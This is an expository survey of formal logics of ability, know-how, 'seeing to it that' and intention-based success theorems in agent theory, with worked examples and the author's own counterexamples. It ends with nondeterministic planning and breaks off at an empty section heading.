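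The drawback of proper ability is that it does not extend to consequences. An agent with the ordinary ability to achieve p can also achieve anything that p always brings with it, but this fails for proper ability. In the cold room example, the robot is properly able to make the room warm quickly, since it can force this and the room might otherwise warm slowly. A room that has warmed quickly is warm, but the robot is not properly able to make the room warm, because the room eventually becomes warm in every scenario. A designer who has proved that an agent is properly able to achieve a demanding outcome therefore cannot infer that it is properly able to achieve a less demanding one.

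Nested claims behave even more oddly. An agent that is able to become able to open a door is, in the ordinary sense, already able to open it. But an agent that is properly able to become properly able to open the door is *not* properly able to open it, because an agent is never properly able to bring about what is already the case. If it were already properly able to open the door, it could not be properly able to acquire that ability.

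Singh explains that people use two senses of "able" in such sentences, the ordinary sense for the outer "able" and the proper sense for the inner one. An agent that is able to become properly able to achieve p is then able to achieve p, as one would expect. It is also properly able to achieve p if p stays true once it is true, like an indelible stain on a carpet, or if p keeps recurring, like a switch being on in a house where people use it. For other conditions, the inference to proper ability can fail. Suppose a lamp is certain to flash in a moment, after which the robot can make it flash again or leave it dark. The robot will soon be properly able to make the lamp flash but is not yet, because the first flash is inevitable.

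Singh keeps both notions because proper ability is closer to ordinary usage and the simpler notion is easier to reason with. A designer who only wants a warm room may not care that the room would have warmed anyway.

Proper ability also excludes only outcomes that occur whatever anyone does, which is less than its purpose suggests. Suppose a second heater, on a timer, will warm the room quickly unless the robot turns it off. The robot chooses high heat and the room warms quickly, as it would have if the robot had done nothing. The robot still counts as properly able to warm the room quickly, because in one possible scenario it turns off the timer, leaves its own heater off and the room stays cold. To find out whether the robot made a difference on this occasion, an analyst would have to compare its action with waiting, much as the causal tests of intention compare an action with its alternatives.

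### Seeing to it that something happens

Ability concerns what an agent could do, whereas the logics of "seeing to it that", or stit, also cover what it has done. In *Know-How* (1999), Singh sets out the definition that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff gave in 1988. An agent has seen to it that p if, at some earlier moment, two things were true:

- it had a choice that guaranteed that p would now hold;
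- it had another choice that did not guarantee this.

Singh points out a flaw in this wording, which the cold room example illustrates. The robot that chose medium heat and got lucky had one choice that guaranteed the room would warm quickly, high heat, and another that did not. As worded, the definition implies that the robot saw to it that the room warmed quickly, even though it chose the wrong setting. The definition must also require that the present moment lie on a course of events that the guaranteeing choice left open. Brian Chellas's 1992 version does not have this flaw.

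In the *deliberative stit* that John Horty and Belnap later developed, the agent's present choice must guarantee p, and p must be false on at least one of the futures still open. The second condition serves the same purpose as the extra clause in proper ability. Nobody sees to it that the comet returns, because it returns on every open future.

By 1999, Singh thought the definition should not require that the outcome could have failed to happen. It would be odd to announce that one will see to it that the comet returns, but he attributes the oddity to conversational convention, since promising something implies that it is in doubt. He may be right about promises, but someone deciding whom to thank or blame for an outcome needs to know whether it could have failed to happen, regardless of what anyone announced.

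The table compares the main definitions on the four cases. In the second case, the heater is stuck on medium, so the robot has no high setting to fall back on. "Yes" means the agent has the ability or know-how, carried out the strategy, or saw to the outcome.

| Definition | High heat | Medium heat, window stays shut | Lizzie presses the winning button | The comet returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the strategy do(outcome), as used to define intention | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
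| Singh's ability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Proper ability | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Belnap and Perloff's stit, corrected | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Singh's know-how | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the agent expects the comet and will see it |

None of these definitions excludes all three kinds of luck. Adding the condition for proper ability to the definition of know-how would exclude all three, but the new definition would have the same failures of inference described above.

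Lizzie counts as seeing to it that she wins because the original stit definitions do not mention knowledge. Singh thinks they should, since an agent could hardly see to something without knowing what it was doing.

### Does hitting the bull's-eye show that the player was able to?

Under the formal definitions, an agent can succeed at something without having the ability to do it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny defended this view in the 1970s with the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime. Kenny concluded that the player lacks the ability to hit it because he cannot repeat the throw.

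Kenny used such cases to argue that ability is not a kind of possibility. Whatever happens is possible, but a person may do something without having the ability to do it, as the darts player did. Similarly, if it is possible that one of two things happens, then at least one of them is possible, but Kenny held that ability does not follow this rule. Someone about to draw a card from a shuffled pack lying face down is able to draw a card that is red or black. On Kenny's view, she is neither able to draw a red card nor able to draw a black one, because she has no control over the colour.

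Mark Brown's 1988 logic of ability accounts for both points. According to *Know-How* (1999), Brown associates each situation with several sets of possible worlds, called clusters. Singh interprets each cluster as the possible outcomes of one action. An agent is able to achieve p if p holds throughout at least one cluster. A throw that might land anywhere has a cluster with many misses, so a single hit doesn't prove ability. Drawing a card has a cluster in which every card is red or black, but none in which every card is red, so an agent can guarantee a red or black card without being able to guarantee a red one.

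Singh's definition of ability agrees with Kenny about the darts but not about the cards. No throw by the hopeless player guarantees a bull's-eye, so he lacks the ability to hit one. In the card case, the order of the pack is already fixed, so if the player may take any card, some choice guarantees a red card and another guarantees a black one. She is therefore able to draw either colour and lacks only the know-how. Kenny's verdict on the cards fits Singh's definition of know-how better than his definition of ability.

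Mandelkern and colleagues object that analyses like Brown's misinterpret claims about compulsion. If Ginger "cannot but" eat another cookie, she is unable to avoid eating one and will do so whatever she tries. But if ability requires a guarantee, being unable to avoid eating one means only that nothing she can do guarantees that she won't, so she still might not. Similarly, the robot with the stuck heater can guarantee neither that the room warms quickly nor that it doesn't. On this analysis, the robot "cannot but" warm the room quickly and also "cannot but" fail to, which sounds like a contradiction.

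This is a good objection to Brown's logic as an account of the English word "can", but a weaker objection to a designer's use of forcing. The designer can express compulsion directly, by saying that the outcome occurs in all scenarios, and doesn't have to define it using ability and "not".

### The case for saying that success shows ability

Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, takes the other side on Kenny's example. A terrible darts player hits the bull's-eye by fluke. Afterwards, the player argues that he hit it on that throw, so he was able to hit it on that throw. Boylan finds this argument compelling and thinks that anyone who knows about the hit must concede the conclusion. Because the conclusion concerns only that throw, both sides can agree that a single hit does not show a general ability to hit bull's-eyes. Kenny's remark about repetition seems to concern that general ability.

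The principle that success shows ability also gains support from its contrapositive, that inability rules out success. It sounds contradictory to say that someone cannot hit the bull's-eye on this throw but will.

Matthew Mandelkern describes the result as a conflict between the intuition that being able to do something means having it under control and the intuition that doing something shows you were able to do it. If an uncontrolled success shows ability, ability does not require control. In the card example, the player will draw either a red card or a black one. If success shows ability, she is able to draw a red card or able to draw a black one, but Kenny denied both.

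*Agentive Modals* suggests a way to reduce the conflict. Susie is a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. Before her turn she says, "I can hit the bullseye on this throw." Mandelkern and colleagues judge that this is neither clearly true nor clearly false, because it is equally unclear whether she *would* hit the bullseye if she tried. In their theory, an agent can do something if there is some *practically available* action such that the agent would do that thing if it tried the action. An action is practically available, roughly, if the agent could reasonably settle on it as a way to reach the goal.

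On this theory, the truth of the conditional depends on a single possible world, the one most like the actual world among those where the agent tries. If Susie does throw, that world is the actual one. So if she hits the bull's-eye, it turns out to be true that she would have hit it if she tried, and hence that she was able to. The theory is compatible with Boylan's argument after the throw without implying that Susie could truthfully have said beforehand that she was able to hit the bull's-eye.

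The difference from Singh and Brown is how many outcomes of an action matter. The robot with the stuck heater succeeds if the window stays shut. When it does succeed, it counts as able to warm the room quickly if only that outcome matters, but not if every possible outcome matters. Someone deciding whether to rely on the robot needs the second judgement, because the first can be made only once the room is warm. Repeated trials can provide evidence of the robot's reliability in advance, but a single success provides very little.

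Mandelkern and colleagues argue that we cannot explain luck more simply as success in abnormal circumstances, because an unusual achievement need not be lucky. Susie, a small child, can utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", the opening line of a famous work of philosophy. Doing so would be at least as abnormal for her as hitting a bull's-eye, but she would succeed if she tried.

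Wolfgang Schwarz thinks statements about ability are ambiguous between a weaker reading, on which an accidental performance is enough, and a stronger one, which requires something more. He holds that the stronger reading is central when people discuss what someone ought to do. If he is right, Kenny and Boylan may both be correct about the sense of "able" each has in mind, and a specification should state which sense it uses.

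### When the agent only lacks information

Lizzie's guess raises a different problem from Susie's throw, because Lizzie would succeed reliably if she knew one more fact. Mandelkern and colleagues illustrate what people expect of someone who claims an ability by putting her on a plane that is falling fast. One of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot, and the others ignite the fuel. When the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, Lizzie answers, "I can!" The crew would rightly hold this against her if they found out that she didn't know which button to press. Yet a bystander who knows the wiring could truthfully say that Lizzie can do it and only has to press the seventh button.

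The theory explains both remarks through the rule for practical availability. An action is available only if the agent knows that it is a way to reach the goal, given some description of the situation. Pressing the seventh button is not available to Lizzie as a way of turning on the autopilot if the description includes only what she knows, but it is available if the description includes all the relevant facts. These *subjective* and *objective* readings correspond closely to Singh's know-how and ability.

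Another case shows that lacking information is different from lacking skill. Susie plays against Smith, an expert, and neither knows that the darts are heavier than usual. Smith is able to hit the bull's-eye in the objective sense, since he only has to compensate for the weight. Telling Susie about the weight would not help her. It is *possible* for either of them to hit the bull's-eye, but only Smith has an action that would reliably do it. A designer should therefore give Smith better information, but Susie needs practice or has to be replaced by a different player.

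Singh and Mandelkern and colleagues use "ability" and "know-how" differently. In Singh's theory, know-how entails ability, but not vice versa. Mandelkern and colleagues tentatively conclude that ability entails know-how, but not vice versa. By know-how they mean roughly the knowledge that doing some action guarantees the result, and ability also requires that the agent would succeed if it tried. Their notion of ability, read subjectively, is therefore closer to Singh's know-how than to his ability.

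### Can the knowledge itself be lucky?

In a separate paper, Boylan considers an intellectualist account on which knowing how to do something is, very roughly, knowing an answer to a question about one's abilities. If know-how is factual knowledge, luck should be able to undermine it in the same ways it undermines other factual knowledge. For example, someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock has a true belief about the time, but most philosophers deny that this is knowledge.

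Yuri Cath used a case of this type in 2011 against intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. Charlie wants to change a light bulb and looks up the instructions in a book. The author deliberately filled the book with false instructions, but a printing error in Charlie's copy has replaced the false entry with correct instructions. Charlie understands and believes them. Cath thinks Charlie now knows how to change a light bulb, although his belief about the method is too accidental to count as knowledge.

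Carlotta Pavese has replied that know-how must exclude luck in much the way that factual knowledge does. We value a surgeon's know-how because it explains the surgeon's success, especially intentional success, and Pavese argues that a belief which is true only by accident cannot explain such success. This reply depends on whether luck can prevent an action from being intentional. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser argued in 1994 that if success depends too heavily on luck, the agent did not bring the outcome about intentionally, even if that was its aim. By this standard, Lizzie tried to win and won, but did not win intentionally. Charlie is a harder case. He came by the instructions through luck, but once he has read the page, nothing about changing the bulb is left to chance, and many people would say that he changes it intentionally.

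Singh's definition does not settle whether Charlie has know-how, because the model records only which moments an agent cannot tell apart, not how the agent acquired its information. If the designer includes in the model a moment at which Charlie reads the same text but the fitting works differently, Charlie does not know that the method will work and so lacks know-how, but if the designer leaves that moment out, he has it. A reader of an honest manual could also read the same words and find a different fitting, so including every such possibility would leave nobody with any know-how. The designer must therefore decide how seriously to take the possibility that the instructions are wrong, which requires information about their source as well as about the agent.

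## Must an agent succeed if it intends an outcome and knows how to achieve it?

An agent need not use its know-how, as when the robot in the cold room chooses medium heat. Know-how therefore guarantees success only on the scenarios where the agent uses it. A *success theorem* shows that the outcome does occur on the real scenario. To prove one, a designer has to assume something about how the agent acts, and the theorems below differ mainly in that assumption. The best-known early theorem assumes that the agent is persistent and does not involve know-how.

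### Is persistence enough?

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, set out to make explicit the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Their basic notion is the *persistent goal*. An agent has p as a persistent goal if three conditions hold:

- its goal is that p be true later, though not now;
- it believes that p is false now;
- before it drops the goal, it comes to believe either that p is true or that p will never be true.

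An intention, in their theory, is a persistent goal of bringing something about by an action that the agent believed it was about to perform. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reproduces their success theorem, which they named "From persistence to eventualities":

P-GOAL(p) ∧ □COMPETENT(p) ∧ ¬BEFORE(BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER p)) → ◇p

The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and BEL means "the agent believes that". Each possible world in their model is a single line of time, so "eventually p" means that p will in fact occur. The theorem has three premises:

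- The agent has p as a persistent goal.
- The agent is always competent about p. This sounds like a skill, but it means only that whenever the agent believes p, p is true.
- At some point the agent no longer has the goal, and up to then it has never believed that p will never be true.

Before the agent drops the goal, it must believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. The last premise rules out the second belief, so the agent believes that p is true. Since it is competent about p, p is true.

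Cohen and Levesque also assume that no agent keeps a goal of this kind forever. Even an agent that never gives up hope must therefore drop the goal at some point, so it satisfies the last premise.

Singh objected in 1992 that nothing in this argument requires the agent to do anything. He imagined having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh could easily have this goal, never come to believe that Kohl will not get there, and never wrongly believe that Kohl has. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither man tries and Kohl doesn't know about the goal. Singh summarized the objection as "Fanaticism is no cure for incompetence" in *Combining Intentions and Know-How*.

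One could defend the theorem as showing only that its assumptions cannot all be true in a world where Kohl stays at home, not that the goal causes the climb. In such a world, Singh would keep the goal for ever, wrongly believe that Kohl had arrived, or give up hope. This defence is logically correct, but it makes the theorem little use to a designer. To know that all the premises hold, the designer would already have to know that the agent will one day stop pursuing the goal because it has been achieved.

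Singh called the reasoning backwards. An agent may well drop every intention eventually, but a change inside the agent cannot make events happen outside it.

### Three degrees of commitment

Singh made the same complaint about a result by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they treat beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) as three separate basic notions. They distinguish three kinds of agent by how long each keeps an intention.

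| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until |
|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer among its goals |

Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to an office that has burned down. A blindly committed robot keeps looking for the office, while a single-minded one stops when it learns of the fire. If the office is intact but the sender cancels the delivery, so that the robot no longer has it as a goal, only an open-minded robot stops.

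Rao and Georgeff also assume that an agent eventually drops every intention, whether or not it has carried it out. They call this axiom "no infinite deferral". A blindly committed agent may drop an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so it must eventually believe this. If its beliefs are true, it has succeeded. The same conclusion holds for a single-minded agent that keeps believing that success is possible, and for an open-minded agent that keeps success as a goal.

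The paper points out that these results are weak. They do not use the axiom that agents act on their intentions, so they hold whether or not the agent acts intentionally. The extra conditions for single-minded and open-minded agents are also outside the agent's control.

Rao and Georgeff therefore offer a further theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only intentional actions. They assume that after each action the agent keeps any belief it had that the outcome would follow, which they consider a reasonable assumption in a world free of surprises. Under these conditions, the agent will come to believe that it has succeeded, and if its beliefs are true, it will have succeeded.

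This theorem mentions action but does not require the actions to contribute to the outcome. In the proof, they only preserve the agent's belief that success is possible. The conclusion still depends on the assumption that the agent will drop the intention. Singh could spend his days intentionally sorting stamps and watering plants, still believe that Kohl might climb Everest, and satisfy the theorem's conditions.

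### A repair that brings in the agent's plans

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, try to keep Cohen and Levesque's theory while meeting Singh's objections. They replace the theory's original basis for success with a stronger ban on procrastination. An agent with a persistent goal must at some point form a strong intention, unless it comes to think the goal impossible before dropping it. An agent has a strong intention when it believes that it is about to carry out a particular series of actions and that the goal will then be true. If that belief is correct, the agent succeeds.

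In the Everest case, Singh would at some point have to believe correctly that his own actions were about to put Kohl on the summit. This removes the absurdity, because success now follows something the agent does.

However, the new rule makes the strong assumption that committed agents find plans. A researcher may be committed to curing a disease and never lose hope, yet never find a treatment. Under the rule, she must eventually arrive at a plan that she expects to work. A premise about know-how would instead require the designer to check whether the agent has a plan. The rule also requires only that the agent's belief be true. Someone who is convinced that a lottery ticket will win, and happens to be right, meets this condition without any way of forcing the win.

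The same paper fixes a second fault that matters for persistence. In Cohen and Levesque's theory, intending an action means having the persistent goal of *having just done* it, and an agent cannot have a persistent goal that it believes is already met. Creel's thesis describes a climber who must jump and then grab a ledge, but who misses the ledge and lands back on the ground. Under the theory, the climber cannot intend to jump again, having just jumped. Creel and colleagues require instead that an agent intend an action for the sake of some outcome. The climber can then intend a second jump because the first did not bring the ledge within reach. Similarly, a lumberjack can intend one stroke after another because each is meant to deepen the cut.

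Neither repair settles how long an agent should persist. In *Intentions*, Singh accepts that persistence is useful because it lets agents work out each other's strategies and coordinate. But an agent that never gave up would keep pursuing aims that no longer served its goals, and he doubts that any purely qualitative rule can identify the right moment to stop. His theorem requires only that the agent keep its strategy while the strategy is working.

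### Singh's theorem of 1994

Singh's theorem in *Combining Intentions and Know-How* has three premises about the agent at the starting moment:

- The agent has strategy Y.
- On every scenario where the agent carries out Y, p occurs.
- The agent knows how to follow Y.

The conclusion, R F p, means that p occurs on the real scenario. By Singh's definition, the first two premises together mean that the agent intends p.

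The proof also depends on two rules of behaviour. One uses the idea of a *sure action*. An action is sure if the agent knows that it can perform the action and that, whatever happens as a result, it will either have completed the current step of its strategy or still know how to complete it. Under the *sure-action rule*, an agent with at least one sure action performs one, but the rule requires nothing of an agent that has none. The rule is stronger than Allen Newell's principle of rationality, which requires only that the agent select an action it knows will lead to one of its goals.

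The other is the *persistence rule*. The agent keeps its strategy while carrying out the current step, and when that step is complete, it adopts the rest of the strategy. Singh notes that many robots and planning programs already work this way and revise their plans only after a failure.

An example shows how the proof works. A woman wants to swim across a river with an island in the middle. Her strategy is "do(she is on the island); do(she is on the far bank)", and p is the proposition that she is on the far bank. She needs one or two spells of swimming to reach the island, depending on the current. She knows this and can see where she is.

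1. The current step is to reach the island. She is not there yet, but she knows how to get there, so at least one tree of actions lets her knowingly force it. The first action of that tree, swimming, is a sure action.
2. By the sure-action rule, she performs a sure action on the real scenario.
3. She is now either on the island or at a place from which she still knows how to reach it. By the persistence rule, her strategy has not changed, so the same reasoning applies again. Each tree has a finite depth, and Singh concludes that she reaches the island.
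4. By the persistence rule, her strategy is now "do(she is on the far bank)". Knowing how to follow the whole strategy included knowing how to continue from the island.
5. The same argument applies to this step and, in a longer strategy, to each later one. The number of steps is finite, so she carries out the whole strategy on the real scenario.
6. Since p occurs on every scenario where she carries out the strategy, it occurs on the real one.

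This argument explains success without assuming that the agent eventually drops its intention. If the agent drops an intention once it has succeeded, the theorem implies that it will eventually drop it, which Cohen and Levesque assumed.

The conclusion applies to anything that follows from the strategy, not only to what the agent wants. If destroying the munitions plant always destroys the school, and the bomber meets the conditions, the theorem implies that the school will be destroyed. A designer can therefore use the theorem to predict harm as well as success.

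### What happens without each condition?

Singh used the example of a swimmer in a river to show why an agent must both have know-how and act on it. The swimmer can fail if any one of the five conditions is missing.

| Missing condition | What the swimmer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She has strategy Y | She is a strong swimmer, but her strategy is to sunbathe | She stays on the near bank |
| Success with Y brings p | Her strategy is only to reach the island | She reaches it and stops there |
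| She knows how to follow Y | She has never learned to swim but goes in anyway | The current carries her back |
| Sure-action rule | She has the strategy and can swim, but walks away from the river | She never enters the water |
| Persistence rule | Halfway to the island, she decides to go home for lunch | She turns back |

She might still get across by luck in some of these cases, for instance if a passing boat picked her up. The theorem implies only that her success is no longer guaranteed.

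The table also shows why the two rules of behaviour are separate. The woman who walks away has, by assumption, kept the same strategy but does not act on it, whereas the woman who goes home for lunch acts on her strategy at every moment but changes it along the way.

### Oddie and Tichý's earlier version

Graham Oddie and Pavel Tichý had published a success theorem of this general form in 1983, aiming to explain freedom and responsibility. Singh learned of their work only as he was finishing his book. He describes their theory in *Combining Intentions and Know-How*.

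They call an intention *steadfast* if the agent persists with it until the agent succeeds. An agent *commands* a strategy with respect to an outcome if steadfastly intending the outcome is enough to make it follow the strategy successfully. The agent is *able* to achieve the outcome if it commands some strategy that ensures the outcome. They prove that an agent with this ability and a steadfast intention to achieve the outcome will achieve it.

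The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, because the steadfast intention makes the agent follow the strategy, and the strategy ensures the outcome. Oddie and Tichý's notion of ability already includes much of what Singh has to assume about behaviour. On their definition, a strong swimmer is not able to cross a river if she would walk away from it however firmly she intended to cross. On Singh's account, she has the ability and the know-how but breaks the sure-action rule.

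Singh objects that Oddie and Tichý neither define intention formally nor state how intentions and abilities lead to action. He thinks their theorem would hold in general only with constraints like his. His version is more useful for design because a designer can test separately whether an agent knows how to do something and whether it acts on what it knows. Which of the two was missing may matter less for judging responsibility, which was Oddie and Tichý's concern.

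### Must the agent know how to do it the way it intends?

In 1995, Singh published a shorter theorem:

(the agent intends p) ∧ Kh p → R F p

The agent intends p if p occurs in every scenario it has selected, and Kh p means that it knows how to achieve p. The agent again follows two rules. As time passes, it must keep selecting from the scenarios it had already selected, a requirement Singh admits is stronger than necessary. If some action guarantees that the agent keeps to its selected scenarios, it must perform that action or a similar one. Singh compares the result to *liveness* in computing, the property that a system will eventually do what it should.

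The 1994 theorem requires the agent to know how to follow its strategy, whereas the 1995 theorem requires only that it know some way to achieve p, which need not be the route it has selected. This difference makes the 1995 theorem false as stated. The counterexample adapts Singh's 1994 remark that an agent who knows only how to cross by the bridge is not guaranteed to succeed in swimming across. The 1995 paper does not apply that remark to its theorem, so the argument below is this report's own test of the text, not a published refutation.

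Suppose a traveller wants to reach the far bank of a river. He can walk over a bridge, which is certain to work, or try to swim, which he does badly. He has selected only the scenarios on which he swims across. The premises and rules then apply as follows:

1. He reaches the far bank on every selected scenario, so he intends to be there.
2. He knows that walking over the bridge would get him there, so he knows how to achieve it.
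3. Walking over the bridge takes him off his selected scenarios, and entering the water may do so too, because the current may carry him away. No action guarantees that he stays on course.
4. The rule about sure actions therefore does not apply, and he is free to enter the water. If the current sweeps him out to sea, he never reaches the far bank.

Both premises are true and he has broken neither rule, but the conclusion is false.

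A sensible traveller would take the bridge, but the formal rule does not exclude the swim. It requires an agent only to stay on the scenarios it has selected, not to select ones it knows how to realize. A generous reader could take Singh's summary of the theorem to exclude the swim, because it lists acting "rationally given his intentions and know-how" among the conditions.

The designer can close this gap by connecting the two premises: the agent must know how to achieve p by some tree of actions, and every scenario on which it follows that tree must be among those it has selected. The traveller does not meet this condition until he selects the scenarios in which he crosses by the bridge. The 1994 theorem connects the premises through the agent's strategy. If the traveller's strategy is "do(he is in midstream); do(he is on the far bank)", he does not know how to follow it, so the theorem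 does not guarantee that he will succeed. If his strategy is "do(he is on the far bank)", walking over the bridge is a sure action and swimming is not, so he must take the bridge.

### Can an agent put off success for ever?

Step 3 of the 1994 theorem's proof has a different problem. Suppose an agent wants to turn on a lamp and has two actions, "press" and "wait". Pressing the button always turns on the lamp. Waiting changes nothing, and the button still works afterwards. The agent can see the lamp and knows all of this. Its strategy is "do(the lamp is on)".

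Pressing is a sure action, since it completes the strategy. Waiting is also a sure action, because the agent will still know how to turn on the lamp afterwards. Waiting is the first action of the tree "wait, then press", which is finite and certain to work. The sure-action rule requires the agent to perform *one* of its sure actions, so the rule allows it to wait. A moment later the agent is in the same position and may wait again.

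The real scenario can therefore be one in which the agent waits forever. It never drops its strategy and always knows how to carry it out. It performs a sure action at every moment, as the rule requires, but the lamp never comes on, although the theorem implies that it must. Singh does not consider this case in his proof, so this test of the text is also new.

The mistake lies in how the proof uses the depth of a tree. Singh reasons that the agent works its way down a finite tree and must reach the end. That would be true if the agent kept to one tree, but the rule lets it choose again at every moment. At the start, the shortest tree is "press", with a depth of one. The agent instead performs the first action of "wait, then press", which has a depth of two. Afterwards, the shortest tree is again "press". If the agent keeps choosing this way, it never reaches the end of any tree, even though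 every tree is finite.

After the proof, Singh remarks that a strategy can force only those conditions that occur on all scenarios where the agent performs any of the selected actions. If this were an extra premise, it would exclude the lamp example, because the agent can perform selected actions forever while the lamp stays off. But neither the theorem nor the definition of know-how includes such a premise. Adding it would also remove the guarantee of success for almost any agent that can safely pause.

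Singh's illustration of the sure-action rule has the same difficulty. In a story associated with the philosopher Buridan, a donkey stands between two equally tempting bales of hay, cannot choose, and starves. Singh says the rule makes the donkey choose, assuming its only sure actions are steps towards a bale. But standing still for a moment is also a sure action if the donkey can still reach the hay afterwards.

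A deadline would ensure that the donkey reaches a bale. Suppose it is five steps from either bale, each step takes one moment, and it can survive for 100 more moments. It may stand still for 95 moments, but after that only a step towards a bale guarantees that it will reach one in time, so the rule makes it move. A donkey that could not starve might stand there forever. Removing "wait" from its available actions would not help, since it could alternate between stepping left and stepping right forever.

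Singh's theorem is an advance on Cohen and Levesque's because an agent that meets his conditions is always able to succeed. But he has not shown that the agent ever uses this ability, so he is open to his own criticism of Cohen and Levesque, that they failed to rule out endless procrastination.

Whether the 1995 theorem has the same problem depends on what it means for an action to keep the agent "on course". On a loose reading, the agent need only be certain that some selected scenario will still be open after the action. Waiting meets this condition, so the agent can postpone success forever. On a strict reading, *every* scenario that begins with the action must be selected. This rules out waiting, because the lamp never comes on in one of the scenarios that begin with it. If the agent has selected every scenario that begins with a press, it must press.

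The strict reading fails for longer tasks. If the lamp needs two presses, there is a scenario in which the agent presses once and then waits forever. An agent that intends the lamp to come on cannot have selected that scenario, so even pressing does not count as a sure action. No action does, so the rule does not require the agent to do anything.

### Two ways to repair the proof

The simpler fix is to make the agent keep to one tree. It first adopts a tree by which it knows how to achieve the outcome. It performs the tree's first action, then follows one of the smaller trees that it knows will work from there. The remaining tree gets shallower by at least one level with each action, so the agent must finish. If the agent with the lamp adopts "wait, wait, press", it waits twice and then has to press.

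An agent that follows a fixed tree can still react to events, because the tree has different branches for different events. But it cannot switch to a better method that becomes available later. The designer must also be able to identify the tree the agent has adopted, which is hard to establish from behaviour alone.

The other repair lets the agent change its method as long as the number of actions it may still need keeps falling. Write Kh_n p for "the agent knows how to achieve p in at most n actions". This adds a count to Singh's definition of know-how:

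- Kh_0 p if and only if K p.
- For n of at least 1, Kh_n p if and only if K p, or there is an action a such that K(E⟨a⟩true ∧ A[a] Kh_(n−1) p).

The agent starts with some number n for which Kh_n p is true. Under the new rule, until the agent knows that p holds, it must perform an action after which it is sure to know how to achieve p in at most n − 1 actions. The rule then applies again with n − 1 in place of n.

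The proof is by induction on n. If n is 0, the agent knows that p holds, so p is true. If n is larger and the agent does not yet know that p holds, it performs an action of the required kind. In every scenario that can follow, including the real one, it then knows how to achieve p in at most n − 1 actions. So p must hold after at most n actions. Programmers use the same method to prove that a loop ends, by finding a whole number that decreases on every iteration and cannot go below zero.

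If the agent is allowed ten actions, it may wait nine times. With one action left, only pressing the button is certain to turn on the lamp. The limit also stops the donkey from walking back and forth forever.

The count of actions should cover the whole strategy, not each step separately. Suppose the swimmer can land at either end of the island, but rapids make it impossible to swim on from the southern end. Either landing completes the step "do(she is on the island)", so counting each step separately would allow her to land at the southern end. A count over the whole crossing rules that out, because no number of further actions would get her from there to the far bank.

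A designer could instead require only that the agent not postpone success for ever, as Creel and colleagues do in their own theory. That would be enough to prove that the lamp eventually comes on, but it would not limit the delay. The count does, so a designer can use it to see whether a guarantee is worthless in practice. For the safe with a ten-digit code, the agent would be allowed ten billion attempts.

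## What can be guaranteed when no action is certain to work?

Singh's success theorem covers only agents that have a sure action, one that they know will work whatever else happens. Few real actions meet this standard. In *Combining Intentions and Know-How*, Singh observes that he knows how to drive to work, but he gets there only if his car does not break down and the bridge on his route does not collapse. Since either could happen, his definition implies that he doesn't know how to drive to work. By the same reasoning, people and machines would have almost no know-how.

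### Leaving breakdowns out of the model

Singh therefore requires success only under normal conditions. The designer builds a *normal model*, which omits the scenarios with breakdowns and collapsing bridges. Driving gets the driver to work in every remaining scenario, so he has know-how again and the proofs hold as before.

The designer must now decide which conditions are normal. The car needs fuel, a charged battery and sound tyres. The road must be open and the exhaust pipe must be clear. Someone can always add to this list. This is the *qualification problem*, the difficulty of stating every condition under which an action is possible. The related *ramification problem* is the difficulty of stating every effect of an action. For example, driving to work also moves the bag on the back seat and burns fuel that the driver needs to get home. Singh takes both problems from McCarthy and Hayes's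 1969 paper. He says that explicit reasoning about whether a model is normal would require solving both, and he leaves them aside.

The remedy therefore moves the difficulty from the logic to the design of the model, which no proof can check. It also risks circularity. If the designer classes every scenario in which an action fails as abnormal, even a very poor darts player would count as knowing how to hit the bull's-eye. To avoid this, the designer must define normal conditions without referring to success.

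Even a carefully chosen normal model gives no guidance once something has gone wrong, because a driver whose car has broken down is no longer in any situation that the model describes. The model also does not record how often conditions are normal, so a car that fails every third morning and a bridge that collapses once in a thousand years are treated the same if the designer leaves both failures out.

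### Weak, strong and strong cyclic plans

Another approach keeps the failures in the model and grades plans by what they achieve despite them. *Weak, strong, and strong cyclic planning via symbolic model checking* (Cimatti, Pistore, Roveri and Traverso, 2003) distinguishes three grades. A *weak* plan may achieve the goal, a *strong* plan always does, and a *strong cyclic* plan achieves it by trial and error, with success still possible however earlier attempts went.

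Suppose a robot has to get into a locked building and has three ways to try.

| Plan | What can happen | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Force the latch | The door opens, or the latch breaks and the door jams for good | Weak |
| Turn a worn key until the door opens | Each turn opens the door or changes nothing | Strong cyclic |
| Use the side door | The side door opens | Strong |

Only the side door gives the robot know-how in Singh's sense, because Singh's trees of actions are finite and the lock could stick on every turn of the key that a given tree allows.

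Whether a robot that keeps turning the key is guaranteed to open the door depends on a *fairness* assumption. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (2021) contrasts two approaches to FOND planning, in which the agent can see its present state but cannot predict what its actions will do. Strong planning treats every action as adversarial, so the lock may stick for ever. Strong cyclic planning treats every action as fair, so if the robot keeps turning the key, each possible result will occur at some point, including the door opening. Fairness is a reasonable assumption for a worn lock, but not if a guard inside is relocking the door after every turn.

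If each turn works with some fixed probability above zero, independently of the others, the chance that the door never opens is zero. But fairness does not limit how long the robot will need. If each turn has a one in a thousand chance of working, the robot needs 1,000 turns on average, and a plan with a deadline may well fail. *Strong Cyclic Planning Revisited* (Traverso, 1999) presented an algorithm that returns a strong cyclic plan if one exists and otherwise reports failure, so a designer can find out whether trial and error could work.

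### Best-effort strategies

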